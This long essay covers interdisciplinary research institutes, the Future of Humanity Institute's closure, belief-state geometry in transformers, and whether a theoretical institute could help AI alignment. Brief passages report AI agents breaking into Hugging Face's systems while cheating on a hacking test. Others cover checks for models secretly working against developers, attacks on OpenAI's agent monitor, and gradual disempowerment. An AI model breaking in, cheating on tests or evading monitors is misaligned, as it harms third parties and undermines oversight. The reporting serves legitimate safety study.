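In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email in which he had said that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. A critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated, and in August told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed the apology was sincere. It has also told him that the email played no part in the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years earlier, so the email cannot have started the trouble. But the suspension left the institute without its director for seven months, and according to Ough's sources the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else.

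The two accounts can largely be reconciled. The faculty mostly employs philosophers to teach a settled subject, so it probably did lack the administrators to run a group of 40 with millions of pounds to spend. Sandberg himself gives limited capacity as one reason the money went unspent. The institute then did little to make the work easier. The same faculty housed the Global Priorities Institute, another young centre concerned with big questions, which was still open in November 2024. Ough calls it "less zany" and easier for academics to understand. So the faculty's rules did not force every institute of this kind to close, but they may have done so for one that wanted to hire quickly, from many fields, and outside the usual grades. The faculty's papers on the freeze would show which complaint came first, but they are not public.

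To resolve its difficulties, the institute's leaders considered appointing a chief executive under Bostrom, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, or leaving the university. Staff hesitated to give up the Oxford name. Bostrom now wishes he had closed the institute himself in 2019 or 2020.

### Where the people and ideas went

The AI governance group became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh had already left to help set up a sister centre on existential risk at Cambridge in 2012. A project on how many jobs computers might take over, known for its widely misread estimate of 47%, continued elsewhere in Oxford. Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. Others went to AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

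The institute seems to have planned this dispersal for its topics, though not for itself. It is harder to say how much credit it deserves. Sandberg admits that it was not the only early actor on many subjects, and that its outside associates often did most of the work of building the field. Nearly everyone who has written about its influence worked there or admired it. Its terms, such as "existential risk" and "information hazard" (true information that could do harm if it spread), have lasted in the sense that they are still widely used. Ten years is too short to test whether most of its warnings were right.

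### Who could end the money, and who could hire

The institutes differed on both points:

| Institute | Who could end the funding | Who controlled hiring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Computer Laboratory | The armed forces, for most of it | Von Foerster, as long as he had grants | Closed after about 17 years |
| Ecological synthesis centre | The NSF at first, later no single sponsor | The centre for residents, group leaders for visitors | Still open after 31 years |
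| Future of Humanity Institute | Its donors, but the faculty could block new money | The Faculty of Philosophy | Closed after 19 years |
| Santa Fe Institute | No single donor or agency | The institute itself | Still open after 42 years |

Von Foerster could hire almost anyone he liked until his funding ended, while Bostrom had more money than any earlier director in his faculty but no power to spend it on staff. In each case, one outside body could stop the institute's work, and did so for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the research. Congress wanted to keep the armed forces out of civilian science, and the faculty wanted, on the most charitable reading, a smaller administrative burden. By the time it mattered, neither of the two surviving institutes was under a body with that power. Santa Fe suffered when its donors became cautious after the financial crisis, but it could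 cut salaries and carry on because its trustees made the decision and the donors did not all leave together.

Independence has drawbacks that the table leaves out. Santa Fe has to pay for its own building, accountants and fundraisers, and it can't offer its fellows the name of a famous university. FHI might have faced the same drawbacks if it had left Oxford in 2020. Its governance group's success outside Oxford suggests that it could have kept its main donor, but it would have depended heavily on that one foundation, a position close to the one that led the laboratory in Illinois to close.

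Leadership may matter as well. Von Foerster ran his laboratory from beginning to end, and Bostrom was FHI's only director. Santa Fe has had several presidents since George Cowan stepped down in 1991, and NCEAS has changed directors more than once. This may be partly because any institute that lasts for decades has to replace its leaders at some point. But at both institutes that closed, the founder handled dealings with the university. When Oxford suspended Bostrom, his colleagues had nobody else with the standing to negotiate for them.

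## What have cross-disciplinary groups produced for AI alignment so far?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. It is hard partly because developers don't write a modern system's behaviour line by line. They adjust billions of numbers in a network until it performs well, and they can't tell from the numbers alone what the network has learned or how it will act in a new situation. Machine-learning researchers do most of the work on the problem. Philosophers at the Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere took it up early, and a few small groups have since tried to bring in physics, biology and the study of complex systems.

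The work most closely linked to Santa Fe began with James Crutchfield, a physicist who left Berkeley for the institute. He studied how well anyone can predict a partly random source. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, so some of his former co-authors thought his theory might show what such a model has to keep track of.

### How much of the past does a forecaster need?

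Crutchfield's theory, computational mechanics, grew out of methods for detecting chaos in turbulent fluids, according to *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017). He and Karl Young published an early version in 1989, around the time he first visited Santa Fe, so the institute probably gave him time and colleagues rather than the idea.

Take a source that emits zeros and ones but never two zeros in a row. After a one, either digit is equally likely. After a zero, the next digit is always a one. A forecaster needs only the last digit and can forget the rest. Crutchfield's rule is to put two histories in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. Here there are two:

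| Causal state | Histories it contains | Next digit | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Those ending in 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2/3 |
| B | Those ending in 0 | Always 1 | 1/3 |

The source moves from A to B half the time and always returns to A on the next step, so it spends half as long in B as in A. It stores 2/3 × log₂(3/2) + 1/3 × log₂(3), or about 0.918 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

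By the same formula, a source that alternates zeros and ones stores exactly 1 bit, and a tossed coin stores none, because earlier tosses do not help to predict the next one. The measure gives pure randomness a complexity of zero, unlike the definition by program length, which ranked monkeys' typing above *Finnegans Wake*. In *Computational Mechanics* (1999), a Santa Fe working paper, Cosma Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no smaller set of states gives equally accurate forecasts. George Cowan lacked this sort of exact measure in 1987, but it applies only to things that a researcher can treat as a stream of symbols.

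Often the forecaster cannot tell which state the source is in. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) includes a source in which ones come only in runs of even length. In state A the source has emitted an even number of ones since the last zero and may emit either digit. In state B the number is odd, so another one must follow. Someone who starts watching partway through has to work with probabilities:

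| Digits seen so far | Probability of A | Probability of B | Chance that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 110 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers call the probabilities a forecaster assigns to the hidden states a belief state, without implying that the forecaster is conscious. With two hidden states, every possible belief state is a point on a line segment, and with three it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state.

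### A fractal inside a transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a neural network forms such beliefs. Two of the team, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, had founded the research organisation Simplex. Riechers and Sarah Marzen had both written papers with Crutchfield.

The experiment used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. The hidden state stays the same 90% of the time from one step to the next, and the source emits the current state's own letter 85% of the time. After a single A, an ideal observer gives the A state a probability of 85%. A second A raises this to 97%, while a B instead lowers it to 36% and gives the B state 59%. Each set of three probabilities is a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

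The team trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next letter without telling it about the hidden states. It had four layers and saw at most ten letters at a time. At each letter, every layer passes on a list of 64 numbers, its activations. The team looked for weighted sums of these numbers that would give the ideal observer's three probabilities, and the result closely reproduced the fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training. When the team shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched the letter sequences, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the method does not find a fractal in just any set of numbers.

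The Mess3 result does not show whether the network represents beliefs or only forecasts of the next letter, because in Mess3 the two carry the same information. The team therefore used another source, which emits two random digits and then a third that is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. An ideal observer of this source moves among 36 beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Distances between the network's internal points closely matched distances between the beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched those between the forecasts (0.31). The team found this pattern only by combining the activations of all the layers, since no single layer contained all of it.

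The result was striking because the team had derived a complicated shape from theory before looking for it. But it showed only that the information was present in the network, and Shai and his colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested whether the network used it. A network can also predict well without this layout. In a hackathon on the subject, Rick Goldstein set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the three-digit task perfectly, and it did not hold the beliefs in this simple form.

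### What Simplex found next

Simplex (2025) described three further projects in a progress report. In the first, the researchers studied how a transformer can produce these beliefs. An ideal observer updates a belief one letter at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism adds up contributions from all the earlier letters at once. The researchers worked out the best beliefs such a sum could give, which form a distorted version of the full shape. They found roughly that distorted shape after the first attention step and the full shape after the next processing step. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives the details.

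The second project was about how networks learn from a prompt. Suppose a network has trained on sequences from 29 coins, whose chances of heads run in even steps from 1/30 to 29/30, and now sees tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, its ideal forecast is 50% heads, which is correct. After one head, the coins biased towards heads become more likely, so the forecast worsens to about 66%. It recovers only after many more tosses. The trained networks behaved this way, so their performance on one task depended on the other tasks in their training data.

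The third project trained transformers on data sources that no finite set of ordinary hidden states could reproduce but that the mathematics of quantum theory describes with a few numbers. The transformers learned this compact description. They ran on ordinary computers, so the finding is about which mathematics summarises the data most briefly, not about quantum hardware.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on a single stream of tokens that combined five independent sources, each with three hidden states. A joint belief, which assigns a probability to every combination of states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, whereas five separate beliefs need only two each, or ten in all. The network's activations occupied about 11 dimensions, with the five beliefs in nearly separate parts of that space. When the team added noise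 that made separate beliefs less accurate, the network still learned separate beliefs first and used more dimensions later. If large models do the same, researchers could study them one part at a time. But this network had four layers and trained mostly on sequences of eight tokens.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to sources that influence one another, such as simulated agents playing a game of telephone. With three agents, a joint belief would need 728 dimensions and separate beliefs only 24, and the transformers used close to 24. When the team replaced the network's belief about one agent, the network's forecasts moved about 98% of the way to those that fit the new belief. This is much better evidence that the network uses its beliefs, although the method did not work for every source. Hiding one agent's moves from the network also made the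 beliefs harder to separate, which may matter in practice because a real model rarely sees everything that the people and programs around it do.

### From strings of letters to English

All these networks were small and had trained on artificial data. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied six openly available language models from Alibaba, Meta and Google, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters each. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden source without explanation. Across 40 sources, simple weighted sums of the activations at the best layer recovered 83% to 99% of the variation in the ideal beliefs. Inserting the right belief into the activations left the forecasts about as good as before, but inserting an unrelated one made them much worse.

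Three-quarters of the sources were new designs, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. But the researchers chose sources the models could predict well, and the results may be weaker for sources the models predict poorly. The models also needed 5,000 to 10,000 letters before their forecasts stabilized. Even then, the model the team examined most closely typically forecast only about as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters. The team found signs that the activations held more information than the forecasts reflected. The smallest model did worse on several sources, and none of the sequences was ordinary language.

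At Columbia University, Alexandru-Iulius Jerpelea objected that the original experiment was "purely synthetic" and designed a more realistic one. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking English while he nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The direction usually stayed the same from one word to the next, but about once in 20 words it moved to a neighbour on an imaginary ring. He then trained a smaller model, with 110 million parameters, on the text alone. For comparison, he trained another on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven:

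| Who is tracking the direction | Variation in the ideal beliefs recovered | Correct guesses of the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 100% | 76% |
| Model trained on the ring text | 49% | 58% |
| Model trained on text with free jumps | 41% | 52% |

The model tracked the hidden direction, but most of its success came from recognising the eight styles. The comparison model did nearly as well without exposure to the ring. The model's internal arrangement of the eight directions is better evidence. Jerpelea compared all 2,520 ways of ordering them on a ring, and the true order fitted best. In the comparison model, the true order did not stand out.

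The hardest test is to find beliefs that researchers didn't build into a model. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them in Google's Gemma-2-9B as it processed ordinary text. He used a tool to break the model's activations into thousands of separate features, then grouped the features that seemed to work together. Thirteen groups formed a triangle or a similar shape. Such a shape can appear even if each feature merely covers its own part of it, so he tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next word better than the best single feature did. It did for five of the 13 groups on at least one of two sets of examples.

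Levinson calls this preliminary evidence, which is fair. His abstract says that none of three randomly assembled groups passed. A caption in the paper says that one did, but the figures beneath it show none. When he pushed the model's activations towards a corner of each triangle, the random groups often scored as well as the real ones. Only one group did well on both tests. Its corners seemed to stand for the first, second and third person, and the second-person corner was hard to recognise even in unaltered text.

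### Who uses it?

Most of the people testing these ideas have ties to Simplex. Levinson received a scholarship from it, three members of the team that studied the six language models work there, and two of Ehrlich's co-authors, Fernando Rosas and Alexander Boyd, also worked on the Simplex study of separate beliefs. These ties don't discredit the results, since Levinson's are lukewarm, but the theory has had few tests by people with no stake in it, and Jerpelea's may be one of them.

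Other researchers have reached similar findings using their own approaches. According to *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), small transformers reproduced exact probabilities on tasks with known answers, while simpler networks of the same capacity failed badly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) cites both the 2024 and 2026 Simplex papers, though a citation does not show that anyone used the method.

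The UK government's AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded Ehrlich's team, and the Astera Institute funds Simplex. Shallow Review's *Representation structure and geometry*, a survey of alignment research, estimates that 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on the geometry of what networks represent, in several groups including Simplex. No AI company appears to use belief geometry to decide whether a model is safe to release.

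### A fellowship for people from other fields

Two of the 2024 paper's five authors, including Shai, listed PIBBSS among their affiliations. PIBBSS, short for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, is now called Principles of Intelligence. It looks for parallels between intelligent behaviour in nature, society and machines. In its main programme, researchers from other fields, usually with a doctorate or close to one, work with AI safety mentors for a few months. The Santa Fe Institute also temporarily brings in people whose careers are elsewhere, but the programme's organisers hope participants will move into AI safety permanently.

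PIBBSS has assessed itself fairly frankly. After one of the early fellowships, the organisers were happy with the research but thought too little of it had been written up for others to read during the programme. In its review of the 2024 fellowship, PIBBSS reported that several early- and mid-career researchers had moved into AI safety. It also reported that more senior fellows had produced more complete work, though selection may explain this, as with university centres. The organisers quoted a mentor who called one fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper" in the study of how neural networks work internally, which is good for a newcomer to the field.

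PIBBSS can reasonably claim some credit for the belief-state work. It and Apart, a group that organises research sprints, ran the hackathon where Goldstein built his counterexample and another participant found the same geometry in an older kind of network. Shai's team cited both projects. It is unclear how much the fellowship itself contributed.

### The Prague group

The Alignment of Complex Systems group works at Charles University in Prague. Its coordinator is Jan Kulveit, a physicist who studied networks before he led the Covid-19 forecasts at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Center for Theoretical Study's *Natural and artificial intelligence* lists machine learning, information theory, network theory, ecology and active inference among the group's sources. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which organisms act to keep their surroundings predictable.

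The group starts from the objection that most alignment research looks at one boundary at a time, such as the one between a developer and its model. Companies must also answer to their customers and governments to their citizens, and a failure at one boundary can cause failures at the others. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Nora Ammann and four co-authors, develops this idea. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and take part. If AI systems gradually replace people in these roles, institutions could stop serving human interests without any machine seizing power. The argument is plausible, and researchers outside the group have adopted its name for the problem, but its main claim concerns whole societies over many years, so it cannot be tested in a laboratory.

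Some of the group's other work is easier to check. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, its members and colleagues asked language models to choose between items based on descriptions written by people or by other models. The models favoured the descriptions written by models, which could put people at a disadvantage if companies use such systems to screen applications or products. By contrast, Kulveit's December 2024 essay "Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology" is based mostly on long conversations with chatbots. It distinguishes a model's surface habits from its trained character and from the text-predicting machinery underneath. Many people who use these systems find this kind of description helpful, but it has not yet produced a precise prediction like the fractal.

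The cross-disciplinary groups overlap a good deal. Ammann co-founded PIBBSS, and one member of the Prague group has led the PIBBSS fellowship. Two organisations may therefore reflect the judgement of the same few people.

### Artificial intelligence at Santa Fe

The Santa Fe Institute has no alignment programme comparable to these. Its best-known recent work on AI examines what people mean when they call machines intelligent. In a 2023 *PNAS* article, *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Melanie Mitchell and the institute's president, David Krakauer, cited a poll of language researchers, who split 51% to 49% on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. They took neither side, suggesting that there may be several kinds of understanding and that researchers need to learn which kind suits which problem.

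In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), David Krakauer, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell examined the claim that new abilities emerge as models grow. AI researchers often mean by this that a test score jumps suddenly. In complexity science, emergence requires that a few large-scale quantities can describe a system without the details of its parts. A physicist, for example, can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the positions of its molecules. To claim emergence in a language model, researchers would need to find similar quantities inside it. They also argued that intelligence means doing more with less, so solving harder problems with ever larger models is not enough to show it.

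This is a useful standard, and the belief-state experiments come closer to meeting it than test scores do, since three probabilities can stand in for a list of 64 activations. But neither paper offers a method for making a model safer. Mitchell's experimental work gives other researchers more to use. She and colleagues built ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles that each test one idea, such as "inside" or "above", and other teams have used it to train and test their systems. In 2025 her group reported that some models matched people's scores when given the puzzles as text, but the rules they gave for their answers often relied on superficial shortcuts. This matters for alignment because a system that passes a test by using a shortcut can fail when the shortcut stops working.

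### Does it bear on present AI systems?

The most serious obstacle for the belief-state work is that researchers must know the rules of the source. They can calculate an ideal observer's beliefs about Mess3 because they wrote its rules, but nobody can write down the rules that generate English. Shai and colleagues also expected that the full set of beliefs about ordinary language would need more dimensions than a network has, so a real model would have to compress them in ways the theory doesn't yet specify. Tracking separate beliefs may ease this problem. Ehrlich and colleagues called finding beliefs without knowing them in advance the pivotal next step, and Levinson's search shows that this is still far off.

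The theory also covers prediction, while alignment is largely about what a system does. After training a model to predict, companies train it further to follow instructions and complete long tasks. Knowing which situation a model has inferred it is in, such as a safety test or real use, would help an inspector but would not show what the model will do next. The agents in Ehrlich's experiments act, but the network only predicts them.

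Some people in AI safety also think that such "blue sky" work will arrive too late to help if AI advances very fast. The PIBBSS fellowship's lead, who posts as clem_acs, replied that a better understanding of agency, minds and learning would be valuable in many possible futures and could inform practical work soon, provided the theorists stay close to experiments. The lead has an interest in defending this research, but the condition about experiments is sensible, and Simplex has largely met it. One reader of the Simplex report worried instead that understanding how networks represent the world might help companies build more powerful systems sooner than it helps anyone control them.

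In an earlier funding request, Simplex said it aimed to stress-test its approach, create rigorous benchmarks for AI safety, and develop a science of what AI systems can do. Nearly all the work described here falls under the first aim.

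## Does a small theoretical institute suit the alignment problem?

The groups that have brought other fields into alignment research are small. A founder with more money might instead copy the Santa Fe Institute, which has many visitors and no laboratory. That would be sensible if alignment research lacks ideas, but if it lacks access to the most capable models, the institute would have to wait for others to test its ideas.

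### The argument for an institute

People who work on alignment disagree about what the problem is. Melanie Mitchell wrote in a 2022 column for Quanta Magazine that the field looks to many outsiders like "something like a religion". She cited the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who divides the field into Orthodox and Reform branches. The Orthodox worry almost entirely about AI that deceives people while working to destroy them, but Reform members worry at least as much about bad people with powerful AI.

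The Santa Fe Institute, where Mitchell works, thinks better concepts would help. It describes a project on the foundations of AI that starts from weaknesses in how scientists understand intelligence. The National Science Foundation paid for workshops on the same theme, and according to the grant database Grantome, the organisers promised to end with a detailed proposal for an institute. But they wanted breakthroughs in AI as well as more trustworthy systems, and people who think AI is already advancing too fast may not want the breakthroughs.

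Nora Ammann of PIBBSS makes a case closer to alignment. In *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, she says that nobody can examine future AI systems yet and that they may be very different from today's. She therefore wants researchers to approach them from several fields with different assumptions and see where the answers agree. An online essay, *A multi-disciplinary view on AI safety research*, adds that people who only experiment on existing systems will always be following the industry. *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"*, a proposal to replace the Future of Humanity Institute, says that no place is left for broad research on humanity's future.

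The best evidence of a missing concept comes from a researcher who had access to investigate a break-in by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside researchers who investigated, admitted afterwards that he lacked good ways to understand what AI agents are doing and aiming at when many of them work together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Complexity scientists study groups of interacting agents, so an institute could reasonably take this up.

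An institute would also be cheap. The Sloan Foundation gave the Santa Fe Institute $45,200 for a workshop on how research disciplines engage with AI. Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) pays its affiliated researchers $6,000 to $10,000 a month, so ten would cost about $1 million a year.

Scientists who don't work for AI companies are also freer to criticise them. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. They later said they feared the company was retreating from a promise to let in outside evaluators (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That doesn't prove OpenAI fired them for their opinions, but a visiting professor wouldn't have to worry about being fired by the company.

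### Where the evidence is

The first argument against an institute is that it would be outside the frontier labs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "most research happens within the frontier labs" and that outsiders therefore struggle to judge how fast AI is improving, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He was defending outside evaluators, but his point also applies to theorists.

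He was responding to a report by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and found that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The figure depends on some debatable choices, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

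Some of the models behind the estimate were unreleased, so a theorist in Santa Fe would not have had access to them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions prevent outside scientists from building on the findings in the usual way.

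### Who gets inside

Access improved during 2026, but only for a few organisations. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six people got company computers, desks and internal tools, and may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

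OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a separate job for each. Apollo, for instance, will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics said this was much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen the ones it has. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack got six days on site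 and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents.

The work doesn't take many people. Bot Mutiny puts METR's effort at Anthropic at about two and a half full-time staff, which over eleven weeks comes to roughly half a year's work for one person. METR also reports that two people, one of its own and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents and found several new weaknesses. An institute the size of Santa Fe could easily spare that much time.

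A theoretical institute would find it harder to qualify for access to companies' confidential information. Companies have so far chosen groups with a record of testing models, and a company that redacts reports line by line is unlikely to welcome an open institute with a thousand visitors a year. Even METR, which has written rules for protecting confidential information, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes no sensitive information got out. A theoretical institute would have to run part of itself quite differently from Santa Fe to hold such information at all.

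### What the money pays for

Outside groups can now raise large sums. METR reported in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than four times what the Santa Fe Institute spent in 2024. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and refuses payment from AI companies, although it accepts free use of their models.

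Some evaluators have other business with the companies they assess. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the company they assess. An institute with its own donors would easily meet that condition.

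However, donors seem to prefer experiments. In a 2025 call for AI safety research, Open Philanthropy asked for work such as finding realistic inputs that make a model pursue goals nobody gave it. An outside group can do that with models anyone can use. Open Philanthropy also funds work closer to theory through Principles of Intelligence, whose grants support individual researchers for months, but an institute needs support for decades.

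The National Science Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute have also funded theory with public money, but only for single projects.

### Machines that do the experiments

A theoretical institute also has to compete with AI models that do research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8 worked on alignment by itself. Five copies of Claude worked on each of ten kinds of model misbehavior, such as flattering users or lying under pressure. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and saw the model's score before trying again. The copies shared their results on a forum and worked for up to 48 hours.

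The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that a method closes. If a model is honest in 40% of cases and training raises this to 70%, the method has closed half of the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the team combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on just one test scored zero overall.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety worked on seven of the problems, each spending up to eight hours devising a method for one. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On lying, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

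Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a fair contest, because the humans had one attempt and Claude's best score was the highest of about 150. Claude cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people cost $150 an hour. Running five copies for 48 hours comes to $960 per problem, excluding the cost of the processors, while the humans' time comes to at most $4,800 per problem (28 people for eight hours, divided by seven). Jengar (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, reports that automated researchers in an April study spent $18,000 over 800 hours on a different alignment task, or about $22 an hour.

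The most worrying result for a theoretical institute comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that Claude did about as well in 30 runs where it chose its own direction as in 30 that started from a researcher's idea. If experts' ideas don't help, an institute that supplies ideas has less to offer.

But the experts all came from AI safety, and nobody tried the ideas of ecologists or economists. Claude also tended to follow the existing literature. Of its methods for reducing flattery, 98% trained the model on its own unflattering answers, and 95% of its methods for power-seeking belonged to another single family. The team then did two extra runs in which Claude could submit only methods that another model judged novel. The new method for power-seeking did much better in simulated conversations, and the one for flattery did worse. Unusual ideas can therefore help, though here Claude produced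 them itself when asked.

All of this depended on having a test to score against. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that much alignment research has no such test, and that people cannot easily check the answers. They fear that automated researchers will produce convincing work containing systematic errors that neither people nor machines notice, so that developers think they have solved the problem when they haven't. An institute might help with the conceptual task of deciding what to measure, since Mitchell's group has already built tests that other AI researchers use. But institutes can miss errors too. A fault in Santa Fe's artificial stock market went unnoticed for years, even though its builders had no commercial pressure to hurry.

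### Five to eleven years

The time available may settle the question. Three of the Santa Fe Institute's best-known ideas waited this long for a test that changed what careful people could claim for them:

| Idea | First published | Decisive test | Years between | Same delay, starting in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution favours the edge of chaos | 1988 | 1993 | 5 | 2032 |
| Fast-learning traders turn to price charts | 1997 | 2002 | 5 | 2032 |
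| Blood vessels explain the 3/4 exponent | 1997 | 2008 | 11 | 2038 |

The last column is based on the generous assumption that a new institute would publish something important in its first year. The choice of ideas is also generous, since it leaves out any that nobody tested.

Forecasts of fast AI progress end before any of these dates. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates may be wrong or that progress may hit a bottleneck. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither date deserves much confidence, because the first is a commentator's extrapolation and the second is a company's target.

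METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives a slower forecast, in which AI may match people on difficult research projects lasting months "in under a decade" if trends hold. That would leave time for the two five-year delays but probably not for the eleven-year one. If AI takes 20 years or more to reach that level, even the slowest of these ideas would arrive in time.

Measuring the delay in calendar years may also understate the problem. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, five years now bring ten years of progress at the old rate. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times, which would make it between 6.5 and 15 years. By then, a theory based on the models of 2027 would have to apply to very different ones.

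The delay between theory and test could be shorter in alignment than it was at Santa Fe. Scientists can train a neural network and look inside it, but they have no comparable way to study a shrew's arteries. They first tested the belief-state theory on a small transformer and were testing it on large language models within two years, although it is still unclear whether the theory holds for ordinary text.

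### Ways around the problem

An institute could send fellows into a company. This option has the best recent evidence, because METR's staff have done useful work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in a few weeks. But the fellows would return with knowledge they could not fully share, and an institute like Santa Fe mainly offers free conversation between visitors. An institute would do better to send people with a narrow question, such as whether a proposed measure of cooperation between agents works on real logs.

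With a partner laboratory, the institute would not have to hold secrets itself. Alan Perelson's work with HIV doctors is the best precedent among people linked to Santa Fe. For alignment, the obvious partner is an evaluation group such as METR, which has access and money but, by Greenblatt's account, is short of methods for groups of agents. There is no evidence yet that such a partnership would work. METR would have to want it, and the companies would have to let METR share what it sees.

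Computing grants would help a small institute less than they seem to, because they can't buy access to unreleased models. The experiments in the August study needed one processor for half an hour at a time, which a small institute could pay for itself. But the experiment that mattered most to a developer used an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, which only Anthropic had. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 that version and about 60 hours, and it reached an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models, including GPT-5, but the company decides who receives them.

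That leaves models whose developers publish the weights. An institute can study these without asking anyone's permission, and visitors can discuss the results freely. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed on small open models still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they ran automated researchers for a week on one with 72 billion parameters. But they didn't check whether the improvements survive long further training, and they expect some of the harder failures to appear only when a model works by itself for days. Even if a theory passed every test on open models, someone with access to the strongest models would still need to test it on them.
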